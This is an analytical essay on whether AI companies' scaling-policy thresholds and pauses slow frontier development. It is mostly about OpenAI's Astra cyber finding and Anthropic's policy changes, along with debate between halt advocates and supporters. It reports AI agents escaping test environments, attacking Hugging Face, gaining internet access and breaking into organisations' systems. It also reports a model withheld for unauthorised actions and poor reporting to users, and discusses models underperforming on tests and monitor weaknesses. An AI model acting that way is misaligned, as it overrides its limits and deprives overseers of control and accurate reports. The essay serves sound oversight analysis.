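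The update to the framework was also late. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the document, when its tests already suggested that a model might be Critical. OpenAI had said it expected to finish an update before that point, though it had not promised to. The update would have been the natural place to set the standard in advance.

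### How much delay the threshold caused

In July, a few weeks before the Astra finding, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks and covered some of Astra's training, though Astra had no part in the attack.

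OpenAI has given two accounts of why it paused. On 18 August, it said it had decided to slow down because of both the attack and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it attributed the two-week pause to the attack alone. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* also attributes the pause to the attack.

The dates of the pause could show which account is right, but OpenAI did not give them in either post. If the two-week pause began before 23 July, it ended before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. The threshold finding then could not have caused the pause, though earlier signs of Astra's abilities might have contributed.

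A second cause makes the effect of the threshold harder to measure even when the dates overlap. Suppose repairs after an incident would keep a training run on hold until date *H*, and the requirements attached to a threshold would keep it on hold until date *T*. The run resumes on

max(*H*, *T*),

and the threshold adds a delay of max(0, *T* − *H*). If the repairs would have taken until 25 August anyway and the threshold's requirements took until 28 August, the threshold delayed the run by three days. If the repairs would have taken until September, the threshold delayed nothing, even though the company could truthfully name it as a reason for the hold.

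The best evidence for a separate effect is therefore any restriction that applied to Astra but not to other advanced models. OpenAI required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. When it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it extended the monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools. It also began to require its strictest security for work involving Astra, citing the possible Critical rating. Those requirements were still holding up a significant number of workloads on 18 August.

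In these cases the threshold probably slowed development, because OpenAI had work that was otherwise ready to continue but had to wait for protections. The delays affected only part of the development and, for the work that resumed by September, lasted weeks at most.

The hold on larger training runs is harder to classify. After the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller experiments, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It cited both the attack and Astra's abilities, but it would have had good reason to take these steps even if no model had come near the Critical threshold.

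The effect on release is easier to bound. The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement of 7 August, so the finding delayed it by at most 27 days, even if OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra at once. The delay was probably shorter, because the company presumably still had ordinary work to do on the model. OpenAI did confirm, however, that it had delayed parts of both the development and the release.

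It is unclear whether the written rule mattered. After the July attack, any company might have been wary of running a more capable hacking model in the same environments. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, yet it kept Mythos Preview from general release for about two months, more than twice the time between OpenAI's first finding on Astra and Astra's release. The cases differ, since Anthropic's partners had access throughout and OpenAI may have begun its safeguards earlier. Still, much of OpenAI's caution could have come from the danger itself. The framework probably made the response faster and more public, because it gave staff an agreed name for the finding and required safeguards during development.

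OpenAI also reported these delays itself, while it faced scrutiny over the attack and had an interest in looking careful. But admitting to "great cost and delays" is unwelcome news for investors. The reported delays leave less room for the kind of doubt that surrounds May 2025, when Anthropic activated its protections without reporting that any work had stopped.

### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI paused again in September, halting training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company contained the incident. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. In its own October account, OpenAI linked the pause to the configuration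 error.

The September pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of the models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It had found no easy route to the internet that would have let the agents hide their activity from its monitors.

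This was the kind of conditional pause that supporters of scaling policies had wanted, because the company stopped, improved its protections and then resumed. But the company paused because of something a model had done, and no test had first placed the model above a threshold. OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge when it had met that condition.

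The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, and the decision to resume training did not depend on their agreement.

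After the July attack, OpenAI also introduced a much faster procedure for pausing training runs and tests. According to Fortune (2026), monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must immediately pause the run or test. Like the rule-out standard, the procedure requires action under uncertainty, but it applies to what a model is doing at the time. If it works as planned, a suspicious run could continue for up to an hour after detection, and a false alarm might delay one run without affecting the rest of the company.

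Anthropic resisted a broader slowdown in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as the measures in the report held. Yet Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The timing suggests that these incidents prompted the pause, which did not stop training altogether.

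### GPT-6.1 Astra and delays for other reasons

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Jain described problems with how well the model stayed within its scope and authorisation and how it reported its actions to users.

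NPR calls the decision a delay, but KBC reports that OpenAI would not release the model. Either way, the company gave up a planned launch because of how the model behaved in its tests. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas these tests measured what it tends to do with its abilities, so a highly capable model might pass them while a weaker one fails.

The Critical threshold may have contributed indirectly to the decision. Once Astra reached it, OpenAI had to guard against harmful actions by the model itself as well as misuse by customers. The successor was presumably at least as capable, so poor behaviour would have mattered more than in a model with modest hacking skills. But Jain explained the decision in terms of OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment, and neither report mentions a new threshold finding. The decision is better evidence that a company can stop a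 release over safety than that a scaling threshold makes it do so.

Anthropic has since disclosed that it delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. The Business Today article summarizes an Axios report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic also told Axios that it might slow down or hold back releases even when this was commercially damaging.

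This delay is the closest Anthropic is publicly known to have come to the training pause that its old stop clause required when security was late. It came after Anthropic had removed that commitment, which might have required the delay. The summary does not identify the model, the length of the delay or any threshold that triggered it. The company may have been following an internal requirement, responding to the summer's incidents, or judging that the weights would be too valuable to leave exposed.

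The cases divide as follows. "None known" means that there is no public report of a stop, which does not exclude an unreported one.

| What set it off | Case | Effect on training or internal work | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | ChatGPT agent, High in biology, July 2025 | None known | Released with added safeguards |
| Threshold | Astra, possibly and then confirmed Critical in cybersecurity, August–September 2026 | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements | Partly delayed, by 27 days at most after the first finding; strongest cyber functions limited |
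| Threshold | Claude Opus 5.5, existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons, September 2026 | None known | Released |
| Threshold | GPT-6 Cyber, Critical in cybersecurity, November 2026 | None known | Limited to vetted customers |
| Threshold and incident | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | On hold until 28 August | No separate effect known |
| Incident | OpenAI, after the attack on Hugging Face, July–August 2026 | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | May have delayed Astra |
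| Incident | Anthropic, apparently after break-ins during tests, summer 2026 | Higher-risk training environments paused for several weeks | None known |
| Incident | OpenAI, after a model gained internet access, September 2026 | 11-day pause in reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | None known |
| Other test results | Claude Mythos Preview, cyber abilities with no matching threshold, April 2026 | None known; heavy internal use continued | General release withheld; a version with more safeguards followed in June |
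| Other test results | GPT-6.1 Astra, unauthorised behaviour and poor reporting to users, September 2026 | None known from this decision | Planned release withheld |
| Security concerns, exact trigger unknown | A recent Anthropic model, disclosed November 2026 | Pretraining delayed | Unknown |

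## Whether safeguards without a stop answer the case for a halt

People who want governments to halt frontier AI development had expected little from company thresholds, and the activation of ASL-3 gave them no reason to change their minds. Anthropic added safeguards, released Claude Opus 4 and went on training larger models. In February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause, several critics felt vindicated. Ruben Bloom, of LessWrong, wrote that he had predicted years earlier that competition would erode such commitments, perhaps all of them.

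Different critics have supplied different parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. The developer decides whether its own models have reached a threshold and whether its protections are good enough.
2. When it can build the protections in time, it adds them, releases the model and trains the next one.
3. When it can't, it rewrites the rule.
4. Nobody knows how to protect people adequately against the gravest danger, AI systems that are more capable than humans and pursue goals of their own.
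5. Company thresholds will therefore not stop development when it needs to stop.

According to this argument, a company carries on whether or not it can build the protections. The argument doesn't strictly depend on the company judging itself, but self-judgement explains why the rule is so easy to rewrite. Someone could accept all of this and still think a halt unwise or impossible. Advocates of a halt also have to show that continuing is more dangerous than stopping, and that governments could enforce a stop.

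### A company that judges itself

Anthropic judges its own compliance. In May 2025 it acted against its immediate commercial interest by adding expensive filters while the evidence was still unclear. Critics doubt that it would act against that interest again if a finding could halt its work.

Karnofsky had admitted that staff felt pressure to conclude that models had not reached the higher thresholds. A LessWrong user called aysja replied that this cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and that the company had responded by removing the consequences of an unwelcome finding. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky answered that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this does not mean a company's governance has failed. He said that the pressure he was describing was psychological and that executives had not imposed it.

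Karnofsky also thinks that staff can write more honestly about a model's dangers when an unwelcome conclusion has no drastic consequences for the company. That is plausible, but a threshold can't halt scaling if crossing it has no consequences. A company that evaluates its own models will struggle to keep the tests honest if failing them carries a severe penalty.

Outside review could help, and Karnofsky wanted reviews of Anthropic's risk reports to start as soon as possible, although the company had committed to them only for extremely capable models. A reviewer would see very sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if the reviewer made unreasonable claims about it. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the work. Karnofsky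 thought government agencies were unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

Even a good reviewer could only advise Anthropic. One commenter could not imagine METR or Britain's AI Security Institute telling Anthropic never to deploy a model, and Anthropic obeying. Another, who seems to work at Anthropic, thought a dozen people would resign and go public if the company hid evidence of danger to avoid regulation. Such resignations can expose a bad decision without reversing it. In 2023, Greenblatt had suggested that staff at AI companies write down in advance what would make them resign publicly, so that they would not gradually get used to rising danger.

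### Protections that are ready in time

Supporters can answer that a conditional pause works as intended when the company meets the condition in time to avoid stopping. Halt advocates can accept this and still deny that ASL-3 made the world much safer. The disagreement depends partly on how far each side thinks the world is from solving the larger problem.

Karnofsky wrote that he does not think in terms of a "logistic success curve", on which the world either adopts far better safety measures than anyone is on course for or is almost certain to meet disaster. A logistic curve gives the probability of a good outcome as

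*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*)),

where *s* is the quality of the safety measures and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. In invented units, if *s* is 7 below *d*, one extra unit of safety raises the probability from 0.09% to 0.25%. If *s* equals *d*, the same improvement raises it from 50% to 73%.

People who place the world near the bottom of this curve will see little value in filters against novice weapon-makers and much more in a halt, because it gives safety research time to catch up. Karnofsky wants the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain", so he considers a modest improvement worth having. He placed the danger ASL-3 addressed, help for novice weapon-makers, outside the highest-stakes category, and valued the work on jailbreaks partly as practice for defending against more serious misuse.

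### Protections that are not ready

After Anthropic released version 3.0, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI companies which promise to do something safe and expensive later always "renege as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with the promise of an ethics board, although Yudkowsky thought Google then broke its side of the bargain.

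Anthropic's misuse filters look like another exception. The company promised strong protections in 2023, before it had them, and paid for them in 2025. The security standard fits Yudkowsky's rule better, since Anthropic narrowed it eight days before the release. A weaker version of his claim is easier to defend, namely that a company may spend money and accept inconvenience for safety but will rewrite a rule that threatens its competitive position.

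Karnofsky accepts something close to this. He expected no frontier company to make a significant pause on its own because of such a policy, and he thought a company that had made the commitment only to look good would probably abandon it once keeping it clearly hurt the company. The commenter who seems to work at Anthropic agreed that a company would pause only if it thought a pause was a good idea anyway. Several of the 2026 pauses fit that description, because they followed incidents and no written threshold had required them.

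The two sides therefore agree fairly closely about how companies will behave. Karnofsky is less troubled by this because he never relied on these policies to produce a pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on protections, try out practices regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. These aims don't depend on an unbreakable promise, but they do depend on companies having some staff who take the policy seriously. Karnofsky said that designing a policy to work without such people was never a good goal.

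### Why a weapons threshold is a poor guide to misalignment

CBRN-3 is about people misusing a model. Halt advocates are mostly worried about *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The two dangers differ in ways that affect every part of a threshold:

| | Misuse by novices | Misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | A person using the model | The model itself |
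| What a test has to measure | How much better people do with the model's help | Whether the model could act against its developers, and whether it would |
| Interference with the test | Participants have little reason to underperform | A capable model might underperform on purpose |
| Available protection | Filters, monitoring and control of the weights | No method that gives high assurance for very capable systems |
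| Effect of withholding release | Removes most of the danger if the weights are secure | Leaves the danger from the model's use inside the company |
| After a failure | The company can usually repair a filter | The company might not get a second chance |

In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt called models' interference with tests a big problem. He thought developers could mostly handle it by checking whether a model was capable of interfering, which is probably easier than preventing interference. He believed testers could tell when the risk of existential catastrophe rose above about 1%, though 0.1% might be harder.

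Habryka thought this might work for a model chosen at random. But a company under a scaling policy has a reason to keep adjusting its models and methods until one passes the test, and that model may still be dangerous. Weapons tests have the same problem, but testers there can at least watch what people manage to do with the model's help, while a model that hides its goals may give them nothing comparable to watch.

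A threshold also needs a protection that the company can put in place. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky gave several reasons why nobody can promise such a protection against misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some of the main risks may not appear until systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand, and much of the research is exploratory. He saw a real chance that researchers would come to understand the danger very well, perhaps because AI greatly speeds up their work, and a real chance that they would have only "an educated guess" about its size. He largely grants that no adequate protection is known, but he still opposes a binding commitment to stop.

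In 2023, Greenblatt pointed out that a rule requiring a good case for a model's safety from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, would be close to a ban, because he thought it quite unlikely that anyone could make such a case within five years. Supporters can therefore reply to the halt advocates that a strict enough misalignment threshold would cause a halt when the danger arrives. But a company also has the most to gain from dropping a requirement when it amounts to a ban. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be able to argue strongly that its AI systems will not commit sabotage, but promises less than that on its own.

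Danger from misaligned systems may also grow gradually, without crossing a clear line. Chris Painter of METR worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were meant to provide that moment, but Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 suggests that they might have led only to a long period of doubt about whether a model had crossed them.

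The activation is therefore evidence about how Anthropic behaves when a test is unclear and the protections are difficult but achievable. Some of the work may also help protect against a misaligned model, since controls on access to the weights could make it harder for the model to copy itself out of the company. But the activation offers very little evidence about how Anthropic would behave if it had no adequate protection to build.

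### Whether governments would do the stopping

Supporters never expected one company's policy to be enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano wrote that a sufficiently competent state would regulate AI immediately, and that if the risk was large, the most realistic response was regulation followed by international coordination. By 2026 Hubinger no longer expected such regulation and saw version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as an attempt to reduce risk through transparency instead.

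If the supporters' plan relied on governments to impose a halt, Anthropic's decision to carry on in May 2025 is weak evidence against it. The laws that followed are stronger evidence, because although they built on company frameworks, Karnofsky wrote that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause in set circumstances.

One commenter objected that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers does contain such a rule. It tells companies to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The commenter is right about the text, but also noted that companies make this determination using the methods in their own scaling policies. The laws in California and New York require developers to have a safety framework and follow it, which may leave a developer free to weaken the framework first. The halt advocates' complaint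 that companies judge themselves therefore also applies to much of the law, although a legal duty makes it riskier for a company to ignore its own policy.

Karnofsky agreed that "We can't leave this up to the companies". One reader wished he had given this point much more prominence than a single sentence two-thirds of the way through a long post. Another, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that political will doesn't simply come from outside and that Anthropic's chief executive could help create it by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

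Defenders replied that Anthropic had supported regulation, funded political groups that favoured it, tried out external audits and opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The reader who had complained about the buried sentence welcomed Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, but thought none of these actions would prevent a race to superintelligence. At least in February 2026, Anthropic was asking for more oversight than existed but much less than halt advocates wanted.

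### What a lone pause would achieve

Suppose the leading developer is *g* months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for *D* months. If the rival continues at the same speed, the world's most advanced AI arrives later by

min(*D*, *g*) months.

If a company with a three-month lead stops for a year, it delays the frontier by three months and resumes nine months behind its rival. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a similar reason for dropping the commitment, saying the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

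This calculation assumes that rivals don't react, and Karnofsky expected some of them to treat a pause as an opportunity. A commenter on his post thought the promise to pause might have changed rivals' behaviour if they had believed it, but wasn't sure. The commenter compared it to nuclear deterrence, which requires a country to seem certain to retaliate even though retaliating after an attack would do it no good. Unlike retaliation, which hurts the attacker, a lone pause mainly hurts the company that pauses and may benefit its rivals.

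The objection to lone pauses also does not address much of what halt advocates want, which is for governments to stop every developer together. Habryka thought Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but he did not want it to stop because of its scaling policy. He thought a company that did so would seem to have sabotaged itself by accident and to be trying to hold back everyone else.

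Garrison Lovely made a different criticism. He wrote that once a company has decided the race is better with it taking part, it can never decide not to race. If falling behind is always a sufficient reason to continue, no level of danger will make the company stop while a rival remains. Anthropic's new promise to delay if it has a significant lead partly answers this, but it doesn't apply in a close race, where the pressure to continue is greatest.

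### Conditional policies or a direct slowdown

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka also revisited a choice that people worried about AI had faced about three years earlier. They could ask governments to slow development directly, for instance by limiting computing power for training, or they could seek conditional commitments from companies and governments to slow down if models reached certain thresholds.

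Habryka thought the results counted heavily against the conditional approach. In his view, no company or country had really signed up to it, and the few that had tried something similar regretted it. He also saw no clear tests that could serve as the conditions. "There are no ifs, there are also no thens," he wrote, and urged people to work on direct regulation instead.

The activation counts against so sweeping a verdict, because a condition named in advance did have a consequence. But he was writing about commitments to slow down, and the consequence in May 2025 was a set of safeguards, so his point still holds for commitments of that kind.

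Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He agreed that political will for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, but thought this counted even more against campaigning for an immediate pause. Testing models for dangerous capabilities and adding protections to match had at least changed company practice and influenced some laws. He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point where the original policy implied it, because the earlier pause would have sacrificed useful alignment research and prevented almost no catastrophic risk.

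Habryka replied that he had been defending measures such as making developers liable for the harm their systems cause, or a moratorium on building data centres, rather than a sudden pause in 2023. He thought the closest anyone had come to success was SB 1047, a Californian bill that never became law and whose liability rules did not depend on capability tests. Ideally, he would have had the halt come at roughly the capabilities he expected in early 2027, but he wanted to start earlier because governments were nowhere near agreeing on one. The two men seem to have disagreed more about how to make a pause possible than about the best time for it.

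Neither approach was fairly tested against the other. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved to plans built around conditional commitments. If so, direct regulation may have made little progress partly because few people were working on it. Karnofsky doubted the premise, saying that interest in capability tests predated scaling policies and that most people in AI safety worked on neither.

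METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described a use for the tests that holds even if Habryka is right about the commitments, because it doesn't require anyone to promise to halt. She wanted independent experts to keep measuring how dangerous AI systems were, so that a catastrophe would not surprise the world. If governments later became more willing to act, they would have better information.

Another commenter, probably Greenblatt, wrote that Habryka's perspective on scaling policies had "aged better than mine" and promised to explain why. The commenter was comparing their views in an earlier post, and Greenblatt's 2023 dialogue with Habryka fits that description. In conceding this, the commenter did not endorse a halt or a switch to direct regulation, and still disagreed with significant parts of what Habryka had just written.

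### How far one case can support either side

Both sides had expected Anthropic to add safeguards if it could, so the activation should hardly change anyone's mind about whether thresholds can stop development. Let *H* be the view that company thresholds won't stop it, and *S* the view that they will when protections are missing. If *E* is what happened in May 2025, then

new odds of *H* against *S* = old odds × *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | *S*).

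The supporters might have given a delay a slightly higher chance. If *H* made an on-time release with safeguards 95% likely and *S* made it 80% likely (both figures are invented), the ratio would be about 1.2, and seeing such a release would move an undecided person from 50% to about 54% in favour of *H*.

The 2026 rewrite is better evidence, but its strength depends on which supporter's view it is tested against. A supporter who believed employees' claims that the policy was binding might have given such a rewrite a 20% chance, compared with a sceptic's 80%. That fourfold difference would raise the same person's confidence in the sceptic's view from 54% to about 83%.

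Karnofsky, by contrast, says he always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and never counted on a company pausing alone. If that was his view in 2023, the rewrite is hardly evidence against him, because he thought it nearly as likely as the sceptics did. But then he has no answer to halt advocates' main point, since he wouldn't expect a company's own threshold to stop development either.
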